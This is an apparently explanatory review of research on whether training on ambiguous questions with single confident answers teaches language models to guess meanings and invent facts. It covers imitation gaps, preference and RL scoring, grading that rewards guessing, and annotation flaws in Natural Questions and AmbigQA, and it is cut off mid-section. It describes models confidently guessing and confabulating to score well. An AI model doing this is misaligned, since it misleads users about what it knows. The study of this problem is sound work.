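# Whether training on answers to ambiguous requests teaches language models to make things up instead of asking

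## What ambiguous requests are and how a model can respond to them

A request to a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) is ambiguous, or underspecified, when it has two or more readings with different right answers, or when it lacks information needed to answer it. For example, "When did the Giants last make the playoffs?" could be about the New York Giants, a football team that last made them in the 2022 season, or the San Francisco Giants, a baseball team that last made them in 2021 and missed them for the fifth year in a row in 2026 (Meridiano, 2026, *MLB: Los Gigantes de San Francisco quedan eliminados*). The right answer also depends on when the question is asked. The football team held the third seed in its conference on December 1 (GMEN HQ, 2026, *Updated NFC playoff picture after Giants survive Week 12 scare against Colts*), so the right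 answer may change by January.

How a model responds to an ambiguous request depends partly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. If most of the training examples show confident answers and few show clarifying questions, the model may learn to guess what people mean. The worry is that this habit leads it to make up facts as well.

Zhang and Choi (2025) note in *Clarify When Necessary* that speakers omit details the listener can infer from the setting. For example, two fans at a ballpark don't need to say "baseball". *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) adds that the omissions are not random, because people tend to skip whatever seems obvious to them. A model that receives only the typed words may have no way to recover the missing details.

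### Kinds of missing information

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) lists most of the common gaps. "Who was the president?" lacks a time and, strictly, a country. "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" lacks a place, since the American and British air dates differ. "Who is Ben Stone?" could refer to several unrelated characters. The answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on the version, because the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films had different actresses. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" doesn't specify whether the scope is a continent, a front or a single battle. The list also includes wording with two senses, such as "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?", where the user may want a translation or a cultural symbol. The taxonomy in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) includes requests that lack a standard of judgement,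 such as one to recommend the best smartwatches available in 2023 without saying what "best" means to the buyer.

One request can have several gaps. The question in Huang and colleagues' title, for example, doesn't specify the championship, the time, or what counts as rich. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) treats such gaps as decision points and describes a user by a set of preferences that, added to the request, leave exactly one solution. The set contains only what the user cares about. A model can make any reasonable assumption about the rest, so it doesn't need to ask about every gap it finds.

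A question can have several right answers without being ambiguous. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, propose that a question is ambiguous if it has valid answers that cannot all be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta conflict, whereas "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all true together. By the same test, "the 2022 season" and "January 2023" count as one answer to the Giants question, since the football season ran into the new year, while 2022 and 2021 count as two.

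The test is stricter than some others in use. Lee and colleagues class "How should I organize my desk?" as unambiguous because several different answers can be good, and they would presumably class the smartwatch request the same way. Huang and colleagues count the smartwatch request as underspecified. The broader definition seems better for studying training data, because a reply that assumes a budget without stating it still relies on a guess about what the user wanted.

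### Five ways to respond

A model can treat the Giants question in at least five ways.

| Response | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Silent guess | "The 2022 season." |
| Stated assumption | "Assuming you mean the New York football team, the 2022 season." |
| List of readings | "The New York football team in the 2022 season, the San Francisco baseball team in 2021." |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean the football team or the baseball team?" |
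| Abstention | "I can't answer that question as it stands." |

A silent guess takes the user the least effort when it is right. When it is wrong, the baseball fan gets a football date with no warning, and Su and Cardie point out that the error can affect later decisions. If the model states its assumption, the user has an extra clause to read but can object, though they then have to ask again and wait for a second answer. The larger the task, the more work is wasted on the first answer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studied research agents, models that search for sources and write long answers, and found that stating an assumption did not guarantee a better answer.

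Listing an answer for each interpretation saves the user a second turn, but the list gets longer as the interpretations multiply. Two possible teams fit in one sentence, but a list of everyone "the president" could mean would be far longer. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) instructs its models to give at most five interpretations, each with its own answer.

A clarifying question adds a turn and delays the answer, and the user's reply may not resolve the ambiguity. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) has a separate category for the ambiguity that users add when they reply vaguely, contradict themselves or get a fact wrong. According to Zhang and Choi, whether a question is worthwhile depends on how much the user values speed over care and on whether one interpretation is much more likely than the others. "She's from Boston" almost never refers to Boston, Georgia, so a model that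 asked which Boston was meant would be asking unnecessarily.

Abstaining looks like the worst response in this example, because a model that knows both dates could have given them. It does prevent errors, but as Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, any system can reach a zero error rate by always abstaining.

People do not fully agree on the best response either. For *AQuA*, Jang and Kim (2026) built a set of questions about photographs, with an intended response for each. The model should answer directly when the question is clear or the picture settles it, list the options when two or three objects fit, and ask when many do. Jang and Kim had crowd workers choose among these responses for 200 of the questions, with three workers per question. The workers' choice matched the intended one on 98 of the 100 easier questions and on 64 of the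 100 that called for a list or a clarifying question. Some of the disagreement was over cases with three or four candidates, where listing and asking both seem sensible. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) studied human choices in an experiment that varied how uncertain the answerer was about the asker's goal and how many options a full answer would have to cover. It predicted that, when there were many options, people would ask back more often if the goal was unclear.

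### The wrong reading and the invented fact

A presumptive answer silently picks one reading. It may be true of that reading and still not be what the user wanted. Confabulation, also called fabrication or hallucination, means stating as fact something that neither the model's knowledge nor its sources support. Suppose a baseball fan asks the Giants question and gets one of these replies:

- "The Giants last made the playoffs in the 2022 season, when they beat the Vikings and then lost to the Eagles."
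- "The Giants last made the playoffs in 2024, when they lost to the Padres."

The reply about the Vikings is accurate in every detail but describes the wrong team, while the reply about the Padres is false whichever team the user meant.

A grader who has only the baseball answer, 2021, will mark both replies wrong. To tell the two failures apart, the grader needs the right answer for each reading. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, named Leicester City as the richest club in the championship, while the dataset's answer was Manchester City. English football's second division is called the Championship, and Leicester has played in it, so GPT-4o may well have given a presumptive answer that the grading counted as a plain mistake.

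The two failures can also occur together. If a model has no record of either team and answers "2022", it has confabulated, even though the date happens to fit New York. A model that had learned the date could give the same answer, so to tell the two cases apart, a tester has to ask about each team by name and see whether the model can answer reliably.

A model can be mostly truthful and still almost never ask for clarification. Jang and Kim scored a model's choice of response separately from whether its statements were true. Before any training on their data, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave replies faithful to the photograph about 80% of the time, but it chose the intended response on under 1% of the questions that called for clarification. The 80% includes replies to clear questions, so we can't tell from it how often the model made things up on the unclear ones.

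### Not knowing what was meant and not knowing the fact

The two failures come from two kinds of uncertainty, which Cole and colleagues call "denotational" and "epistemic". Denotational uncertainty is about what a question means, and epistemic uncertainty is about the answer once the meaning is fixed. A model might be able to answer correctly for either team but have no information about which one the user means. In other cases, the question is clear but the model lacks the answer. For example, "How many people attended the New York Giants' playoff game in Minneapolis in January 2023?" has one meaning but an obscure answer. "How many people attended the Giants' first playoff game?" involves both kinds of uncertainty.

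Cole and colleagues write the probability of an answer a to a question q as P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) P(d | q). For every possible meaning d, the probability of the answer given that meaning is multiplied by the probability that the user intended it, and the results are added up. This total can mislead. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to the football reading and 40% to the baseball reading, and is certain of the correct date for each. Its probability for "2022" is 0.6. Now suppose the user specifies the New York football team, but the model is only 60% sure of the date. The probability of "2022" is again 0.6, but a clarifying question would help only in the first case.

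Working mainly with Google's PaLM model, Cole and colleagues found that answer probabilities helped somewhat in detecting when the model lacked knowledge, but not when a question's meaning was unclear. Their best method for predicting whether a question was ambiguous reached 58% accuracy on a set where 53% of the questions were ambiguous. Sampling ten answers from the model and counting how many matched its top choice was a better guide to when it should abstain.

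The right response depends on whether the model doesn't know what the user means or doesn't know the answer. Zhang and Choi use the question "Who won the US Open?", to which a model might reply "Novak Djokovic". If it first asks which event, and the user says women's singles, it can reply "Coco Gauff", provided that it knows the result. Asking helps only when the user's intent is unclear and the model knows the answer. Otherwise, a model that lacks the answer can honestly only look it up or abstain.

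Huang and colleagues tried to measure how many wrong answers come from questions that don't fully state what the asker wants. They had one model rewrite such questions to be complete and another answer the new versions. On questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, GPT-4o's score for word overlap with the expected answer rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. The rewriting model had seen the expected answers, so the gain is an upper bound. Still, much of what looked like missing knowledge seems to have come from underspecified questions.

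### How training shapes replies

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model example requests with example replies and adjust it to reproduce the replies. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the adjustment makes each token of the example reply more probable, given the request and the tokens before it. If the example reply to the Giants question is "The 2022 season", training makes that answer more probable and alternatives such as "Which team?" less probable. The person who wrote the reply may have known which team the asker meant, or looked up the date, but the example includes only the confident answer, without that background.

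Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same request, with a human or model judge marking the better one. Developers can use these data to train a reward model, a separate model that gives every reply a score r. The probability that reply A beats reply B is usually modeled as 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), so equal scores mean even odds, and training fits the scores to the judges' choices. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly, making preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely relative to a frozen copy from before the training. Both methods use the rejected reply as much as the preferred one. If a judge picks a reply that gives a date over one that asks a clarifying question, training explicitly discourages the question, which an SFT example never does.

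Reinforcement learning (RL) scores replies that the model writes itself and makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score may come from a reward model or from an explicit rule. Jang and Kim used a rule, after SFT had taught the model the possible responses but not how to choose reliably among them. A judge model gave 1 point to a reply that chose the intended response and stated nothing false, 0.7 to one that chose it but got a fact wrong, and 0 to everything else. A guess therefore earns 0 when the intended response to the picture is a question, even if everything in the guess is true. A rule that checked only for an expected answer in the first reply would favour guessing.

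Su and Cardie suspect that ordinary training resembles the latter rule. They think that rewarding replies people rate as helpful teaches models to hide ambiguity they can recognise. Their experiments tested models that were already trained and did not vary the training, so this is an interpretation of the behaviour they saw.

### The hypothesis as three links

The claim that such training teaches models to make things up is really a chain of three claims:

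1. The training data contain ambiguous requests paired with a single confident answer.
2. A model trained on these data learns to answer such requests and not to ask.
3. That habit spreads to questions whose answers the model does not know, where it produces confabulation.

Each link needs its own evidence. Counting the ambiguous questions in a dataset shows what the model was trained on, but not what it learned. To show that the data discourage asking, an experiment has to train the same starting model on two versions of the data that differ only in how they treat ambiguous requests. Otherwise the habit could have come from elsewhere, such as the text the model was trained on before fine-tuning. Evidence that the habit spreads has to come from clear questions with obscure answers, like the one about attendance in Minneapolis, because a false reply to a clear question can't be a true answer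 to another reading of it.

Training might teach a model to guess what users mean without teaching it to make things up. Such a model would always pick a team without asking, always get that team's date right, and still say "I don't know" about the attendance. It would often answer the wrong question.

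## Why imitation and one-turn scoring could teach guessing

We can infer almost directly from the training objective that fine-tuning can teach a model to guess what users mean. To conclude that it also teaches the model to make up facts, we have to assume that the habit of guessing spreads from users' meaning to facts.

### Copying the replies in the data

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 100 copies of "When did the Giants last make the playoffs?" The reply is "The 2022 season" in 70 of them and "2021" in the other 30. None of the replies asks which team the user means. Treat each reply as a single unit, and let f, b and q be the model's probabilities of giving the football answer, giving the baseball answer and asking a question. SFT adjusts the model to minimise

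loss = −(70 log f + 30 log b)

The three probabilities can't add up to more than 1, and q doesn't appear in the loss. Any probability assigned to asking must come out of f and b, which raises the loss. The minimum is at f = 0.7, b = 0.3 and q = 0, the same proportions as in the data. With natural logarithms, the loss there is about 61.1. A model that asked a tenth of the time and kept the same ratio of football to baseball would have a loss of about 71.6.

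The reply users get also depends on how the software picks it. If it samples from the model's probabilities, 70% of users get the football date and 30% get the baseball date, regardless of which team they had in mind. If 70% of users do mean football, the reply fits the user's meaning with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If the software always picks the most likely reply, everyone gets "The 2022 season", which suits only the 70% who mean football. This method also hides rare behaviour. If 10 of the 100 replies had asked which team, sampling would produce that question a tenth of the time, but always picking the most likely reply would never produce it.

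A real model won't reach q = 0. It starts with some tendency to ask, picked up from ordinary text, and it also learns from the other examples in the set. If those include questions about other ambiguous requests, it may ask about the Giants too. The calculation shows which way the 100 examples push the model, and they push it that way even if every reply is true of the team the asker meant.

### What the demonstrator could see

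The people who wrote the 100 replies may all have had good reason to be certain. Someone answering on a baseball forum knows which Giants the question is about, but the model gets only the text of the question. Researchers who train robots and other agents by imitation call this mismatch the imitation gap.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) illustrates how imitation can teach guessing with an agent that starts in the middle of a line and has a goal at one end. The teacher can see the goal and always walks straight to it. The student sees only the nearby squares, so it learns to step left or right with equal probability until it comes near an end. In general, the student learns the average of the teacher's behaviour over the information the student can't see. In the same way, a model trained on 70 confident football answers and 30 confident baseball answers to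 the same ambiguous request learns to guess football 70% of the time and baseball 30%.

The student would do better to explore by walking in one direction until it could see whether the goal was there. The teacher never does this because it doesn't need to, and a student can't imitate behaviour that nobody demonstrates, as *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out. *IGDrivSim* (2024) tested this in a maze. An imitator with a limited view never learned to explore when it was trained on an expert that could see everything. When both had the same view, whether full or partial, the imitator quickly learned the best policy available to it.

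Asking a clarifying question is a way to explore in conversation, so the maze result suggests that people who write example replies should have only the information the model will have and should be free to ask questions. That may not be enough, because writers who are paid to produce answers might guess too.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show how a guess can turn into certainty. They imagine two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. The model itself doesn't know where the prize is, so it opens either box with probability 1/2, which is reasonable. In the records, however, the box that the expert opens always holds the prize. Once the model has opened box 1, it therefore computes

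P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = 1

and it would be just as sure about box 2 if it had opened that one. The correct probability is still 1/2, because a random choice reveals nothing about the boxes. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, since the model treats its own action as evidence about the world. Their remedy is to treat the action as an intervention, written do(a), which leaves the belief about the hidden fact θ where it was: P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ).

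They also simulated a game with five slot-machine arms, in which the expert usually pulled the best one. They ran each kind of imitator three times, for twenty rounds each. The imitator that treated its own choices as evidence tended to repeat them, and in two of the runs it settled on a wrong arm. The imitator that treated its choices as interventions tried more arms, and in all three runs it ended up mostly pulling the best one.

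In a language model, θ can be the writer's intention or anything else the writer knew. Once the model has produced "The 2022 season", it continues as if those words had been written by someone who knew that the user meant football, so it may go on to discuss the Vikings and the Eagles without mentioning baseball. The same could happen with facts. People who write down the attendance at a game have usually looked it up, so once the model has produced a number, the most likely next words are those of someone who knows the number is right. This would explain why a model can sound equally confident when it misreads a request and when it invents a fact.

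Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the visible text reveals most of what the writer knew, and large when the text is ambiguous and the model can't collect more information, as is the case for a model that never asks.

### Answers the model does not know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument about facts in a 2023 talk on truthfulness. According to The Decoder, he described a model as holding a kind of graph of facts from its original training, and fine-tuning as teaching it to turn that graph into replies. Fine-tuning on the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches a model that has the fact to answer from its graph. But if the model lacks the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, training it to give the correct answer, "Solo", teaches it to answer anyway. The people who write the data can't easily avoid this because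 they don't know which facts the model has, and the same problem arises when another model writes the data.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, adds a condition to Schulman's argument. A model that doesn't know the film's name can memorise that one question and answer, which does no harm. It learns to make things up only if it generalises from the example. Goldberg thinks SFT can't avoid the problem, because developers want the model to generalise. RL should do better in the long run, since most invented answers are wrong and score badly.

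Some readers doubted the argument in Goldberg's note. One pointed to OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which models after SFT hallucinated less than both the original model and models after RL. Another replied that the advantage over RL held only for the largest model. A third argued that if fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, it may teach the model the missing fact, so the model would no longer be answering without knowing. These doubts are reasonable, since the note included no experiment. But the InstructGPT comparison doesn't settle the question either, because unlike later experiments on unknown facts, it doesn't separate training answers the model knew from those it didn't.

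The Han Solo question is clear, so this kind of harm doesn't require ambiguity. With the Giants question, the writer may know two things the model doesn't, namely which team the asker meant and when that team last made the playoffs. By Schulman's argument, the example would teach the model to make things up only if the model didn't know the date.

### When a question is worth a turn

SFT trains the model to copy the proportions in the data, whereas RL pushes it towards whatever scores best. Suppose a grader checks only the first reply against what the user meant. The football answer scores 0.7 on average, the baseball answer 0.3 and a clarifying question 0. The highest-scoring policy is to give the football answer every time, even though a model trained only by imitation would give the baseball answer 30% of the time.

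RL also can't reinforce a reply that the model never produces. Goldberg makes this point about "I don't know" and suggests first teaching the phrase with some supervised examples. The same is true of clarifying questions. If SFT has nearly eliminated them, there may be none to reward when the scoring is later changed.

A grader who lets the conversation continue can give the question credit for the answer it leads to. Let g be the probability that the model's best guess is right, a its accuracy after the user has clarified, and c the cost of the extra turn, measured in correct answers. A guess is worth g and a question is worth a − c, so the model should ask when

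a − c > g

A penalty of 0.1 for asking means that the user would accept one more wrong answer in ten to avoid being asked every time. If the model always answers correctly once it knows which team the user means, asking scores 0.9. When the split between the teams is 70/30, guessing scores only 0.7, so the model should ask. When the split is 95/5, guessing scores 0.95, so the model should answer without asking. The two options score the same at 90/10.

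Asking is worth less if the model doesn't know much. Suppose it knows the right date with probability k, whichever team the user means, and can't answer correctly otherwise. With the 70/30 split, guessing is worth 0.7k and asking is worth k − 0.1, so asking is better only if k is above one third. Asking is also worth less if users reply vaguely. If accuracy after the user's reply is 0.8 or less, asking is no better than guessing at 70/30, even for a model that knows both dates.

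### Grading by accuracy

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that the usual way of scoring language models rewards guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know" and a request for clarification. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, because at least one answer has some chance of being right. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed graded this way.

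They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9.

If this penalty deducts L points for a wrong answer, asking beats guessing when (a − g)(1 + L) > c, so a higher penalty justifies asking about less likely misunderstandings. The table gives the expected scores for a model that knows both dates, with 0.1 deducted for the second turn wherever the grader counts it.

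| What the grader scores | Guess, 70/30 | Ask, 70/30 | Guess, 95/5 | Ask, 95/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply, no penalty | 0.70 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| First reply, wrong answers cost 9 | −2.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Whole conversation, no penalty | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Whole conversation, wrong answers cost 9 | −2.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Penalizing wrong first replies is enough to stop the model from guessing when the two readings of a request are 70% and 30% likely. But a clarifying question and "I don't know" both earn 0, so this scoring doesn't favor asking over giving up. Scoring the second turn as well, as some schemes for labelling preference data do, creates an incentive to ask.

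Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the argument in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It includes evidence from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

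Kalai and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which four models from 2025 answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for xAI's Grok 4. A developer who chose methods by accuracy alone would reject the safeguard. When each question stated its scoring rule and the safeguard took that rule into account, every model's score improved at every penalty for wrong answers they tried. Stating the rule wasn't enough by itself. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

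These experiments tested finished models and did not train any under different scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues link scoring to training indirectly, arguing that developers in effect optimise for benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. Their argument is plausible and implies that accuracy grading creates an incentive to guess, but it does not show how much guessing the grading has caused.

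### From unclear questions to unknown facts

When Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5 what "PGGB" stands for, it replied that the letters can mean different things. But it still made up a meaning, "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and presented it as one of the most common.

Such inventions don't necessarily come from ambiguous training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that they begin before fine-tuning, with facts that the training text mentions too rarely for a model to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Grading by accuracy then gives developers little reason to train the model to stop inventing facts. If a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about cellphones, Kalai and colleagues don't count this as an error, because their definition depends only on the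 request and the reply, not on what the user meant. Their theorems therefore can't show that guessing at meanings leads to inventing facts.

A model might track only how likely its best answer is to be right, without separating uncertainty about what a question means (denotational) from uncertainty about the facts (epistemic). If so, learning to answer unclear questions would also teach it to answer clear ones when it is equally unsure. This alone wouldn't make it invent an attendance figure when its best guess has a 1% chance of being right. To do that, it would have to learn a cruder rule, such as giving every question a specific answer.

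The 100 Giants examples all fit that crude rule. If the model knows both dates, they fit equally well with a narrower rule, under which the model chooses a reading and gives the answer if it knows it. A model following the narrower rule would still admit that it doesn't know the attendance. Which rule the model learns therefore depends on what it could do before fine-tuning and on the rest of the fine-tuning data, such as whether that data includes admissions of ignorance. Schulman thought that models could estimate whether they know the answer, at least for simple questions, so it seems they could learn the narrower rule.

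Scoring can teach a model to guess at every question if it can't tell ambiguous questions from obscure ones. Suppose there are 80 ambiguous questions, on which the best guess is right 70% of the time, and 20 obscure ones, on which it is right 1% of the time. The grader scores only the first reply, giving 1 point for a correct answer, -1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A guess then earns an average of 0.4 points on an ambiguous question and loses 0.98 on an obscure one. A model that can tell them apart answers the 80, abstains on the 20 and scores 32. A model that can't must either answer everything, for 12.4 points, or abstain on everything, for 0. It learns to answer everything, because the points it gains on the ambiguous questions outweigh those it loses by making up answers to the obscure ones. If half the questions were obscure, it would lose 29 points by answering everything,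 so it would learn to abstain instead.

With no penalty for wrong answers, even the model that can tell the questions apart would guess on all 100, because a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Training on the obscure questions would then reward invention even without the ambiguous ones. If the grader counted the second turn and kept the penalty, the same model would ask about the 80 ambiguous questions and abstain on the 20 obscure ones.

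An experiment on whether the habit spreads therefore has to control for what the model knows. If the model doesn't know the answers to some of the ambiguous training questions, it may learn to make things up in the way Schulman described, and not because of the ambiguity. To rule this out, the experiment could use only ambiguous questions that the model can answer under every reading. One copy of the model would train on these questions as they stand, and another on the same questions and answers with the team named. If the first copy then invented more answers to clear but obscure questions, learning to guess what a question means would have made it guess at facts too.

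## Ambiguous questions stored with one answer in Natural Questions

The hypothesis starts from the claim that training data pair ambiguous requests with a single confident answer. The best-documented case is Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches that Google researchers released in 2019. They told their annotators to reject ambiguous questions, but when other researchers re-examined the questions with short answers, they found more than one answer for about half of them.

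### From a search to a short answer

In *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues started with searches of at least eight words that several people had typed into Google within a short time. They filtered out most searches that weren't questions and kept the rest if Google's top five results included a Wikipedia page. An annotator then received the question and that one page.

Annotators first decided, from the wording alone, whether the question was good. Ambiguous questions, incomprehensible questions and requests for opinions counted as bad. Annotators rejected 14% of the training questions at this step. For the rest, they looked for a passage that contained the answer and, within it, a short answer such as a name or a date. If the page had no answer, they marked that. The whole task took 80 seconds on average.

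An annotator can reject "Who was the president?" this way, but some ambiguities are apparent only to someone who knows the facts. "When did the Simpsons first air on television?" has two possible answers, because an animated short aired on April 19, 1987, and the prime-time show began on December 17, 1989. An annotator who finds one of these dates on the open page has little reason to look for the other.

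*Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) adapted Natural Questions for systems that have to find the evidence themselves. This version, known as NQ-Open, keeps only the questions with short answers, drops answers of more than five tokens and discards the Wikipedia pages. It has 79,168 questions for training, 8,757 for development and 3,610 for testing.

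In the original training data, 64% of the questions had no short answer, so a model could learn to leave some questions unanswered. NQ-Open omits these questions, along with the page that made each question's meaning clear to the annotator. The imitation gap therefore applies to a model trained on only the question and a date.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) report in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that about 10% of the training questions and 42% of the development questions have several stored answers, presumably because one annotator answered each original training question and five answered each original development question. NQ-Open lists these answers without explaining how they relate. For "What award did leonardo dicaprio won for the revenant?", it lists a BAFTA, an Academy Award and a Golden Globe. Other lists contain variants of one answer,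 such as "lungs" and "the lungs". The usual scoring gives full marks for matching any item on the list, so mentioning the others doesn't raise a model's score.

### Searching for the other answers

For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers re-annotate 14,042 NQ-Open questions. The workers searched Wikipedia freely and wrote down every plausible answer they found. If they found several, they also wrote a minimally edited version of the question for each one. For example, they split "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" into a question about the premiere at the Odeon Leicester Square (November 4, 2001) and one about the release in cinemas (November 16). For questions like "When does the new family guy season come out?", they wrote versions for up to three of the most recent events before 2018.

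Two workers annotated each development and test question, and a third checked their answers unless they matched exactly. One worker annotated each training question, and nobody checked the answers. Workers found more than one answer for 47% of the training questions, about 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions. Min and colleagues think the training figure is lower because one worker misses more answers than two.

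The test figure is probably high because of how NQ-Open selects its questions. It includes a test question if any of five annotators found a short answer, but each training or development question had only one annotator. If each annotator has a 50% chance of finding an answer, the question has a 50% chance of entering the development set but a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of entering the test set. The test set therefore contains more difficult questions, and the other two figures are a better guide to what a model sees in training. If 47% of the 79,168 training questions are ambiguous, that is about 37,000 questions.

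The wording of a question often doesn't show that it is ambiguous. Min and colleagues trained a classifier to detect ambiguity from the question alone, and it was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common label. For example, nothing in "What season does meredith and derek get married in grey's anatomy?" suggests that the characters marry twice, informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. This helps explain why so many ambiguous questions got past the original annotators, who had to judge them before seeing the page.

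Storing a single answer would do less harm if it were always the obvious one. Min and colleagues looked at 15 ambiguous questions for which their best model had given just one of the correct answers. In four cases that answer was arguably the most likely one, but in the other 11 they saw little reason to prefer it. The sample is small, but it suggests that many of these questions have no obvious answer.

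### Disagreement about what counts as ambiguous

The workers often found different answers. Min and colleagues compared the two workers' lists using F1, which is 100 when two lists match and 0 when they have nothing in common, and the average was 60.8. For 24% of the questions, the checker found that one worker had missed an answer or included an invalid one. When two of the researchers repeated 50 of the checks, their answers scored 89.0 against the checkers'. People seem to agree much more on whether a proposed answer is valid than on which answers to propose.

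AmbigQA and *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* define ambiguity differently. AmbigQA treats "Who sings the song what a beautiful name it is?" as ambiguous because the answer could be the group, Hillsong Live, or its lead singer, Brooke Ligertwood. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* uses a stricter test, which counts a band and its vocalist as one reading because both answers can be true together. Lee and colleagues applied that test to 1,679 AmbigQA questions. They changed 206 labels from ambiguous to unambiguous, about a third of those originally labelled ambiguous, and changed 15 the other way.

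The sample can't show how common ambiguity is in the whole dataset, because they had already removed 321 questions whose answers change over time and had balanced the sample across question types. As a rough guide, removing a third of the ambiguous labels from AmbigQA's training set would lower the share labeled ambiguous from 47% to about 31%. That would still leave about 25,000 ambiguous questions in NQ-Open's training data.

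Some stored answers are wrong. For 29.4% of the development questions, the AmbigQA workers' list didn't include the NQ-Open answer. Min and colleagues examined 50 of these cases. The most common cause was a difference in wording, but in 13 of them the NQ-Open answer was incorrect. One named John Fitch as the first person inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame, but Fitch was inducted in 2006 and Thomas Edison in 1973. If the 50 are typical, about 8% of the development questions have a wrong answer.

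Training on the Fitch answer teaches a model a false statement, whereas either *Simpsons* date is a true answer to one reading of the question. Most of the ambiguous examples seem to be like the *Simpsons* question, so training on them more directly encourages a model to assume one reading than to make things up.

### Replies that cover several readings

For *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to write a paragraph for each ambiguous AmbigQA question that gave all the answers and explained why there were several. Their example is "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" A list of two names wouldn't explain that France had two rulers that year because of a revolution. The annotators worked from AmbigQA's answers and Wikipedia, and had to cite a passage for anything they added.

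The finished dataset has 6,316 questions. Stelmakh and colleagues left out 417 that had more than six readings (one had 46) and another 474 because the annotators doubted AmbigQA's readings. The replies average 64.8 words, compared with 2.2 for NQ-Open's answers. *PAQA* (2024) extends AmbigQA by adding clarifying questions.

A developer can therefore train on the same ambiguous question with a two-word answer, an explanatory paragraph or a clarifying question. What the model learns depends on that choice. Short answers are much more common, though. ASQA has 4,353 training questions, about one for every 18 in NQ-Open.

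### Underspecified questions in other benchmarks

Huang and colleagues looked for underspecified questions in four benchmarks: Natural Questions, TriviaQA (quiz questions), and HotpotQA and FRAMES (questions that require combining several facts). They compared ten models on questions with known labels and chose Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as their classifier. It was right on 71% of 855 questions from existing datasets and on 77% of 150 questions that an author trained in linguistics had reviewed.

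They then ran it on 1,000 questions from each of the first three benchmarks and all 824 in FRAMES. It marked 15.9% of the TriviaQA questions and 53.4% of the FRAMES questions as underspecified, and the other two benchmarks fell in between.

These shares are rough. If the classifier were wrong about 26% of clear questions and 26% of underspecified ones, it would flag at least 26% of any dataset as underspecified. It flagged a far smaller share of TriviaQA, so its accuracy must vary between benchmarks, and we can't reliably correct the figures.

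Some of the classifier's reasons were also poor. One FRAMES question asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The classifier flagged it because accounts of how Franz Liszt's father died conflict, but that doesn't make it unclear what the asker means. For a TriviaQA question about the "Wedding March", it listed a song from a 1935 film of *The Wizard of Oz* as a possible reading. The well-known film is from 1939, so the classifier seems to have made this reading up.

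In all four benchmarks, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored significantly lower on the flagged questions than on the others. That could be because the flagged questions were also about more obscure facts. The rewriting experiment tested whether missing information caused the lower scores. Each model answered flagged questions that the other had rewritten, and the expected answers stayed the same. The table shows the percentage scores before and after rewriting, measured by word overlap with the expected answer and by a judge model.

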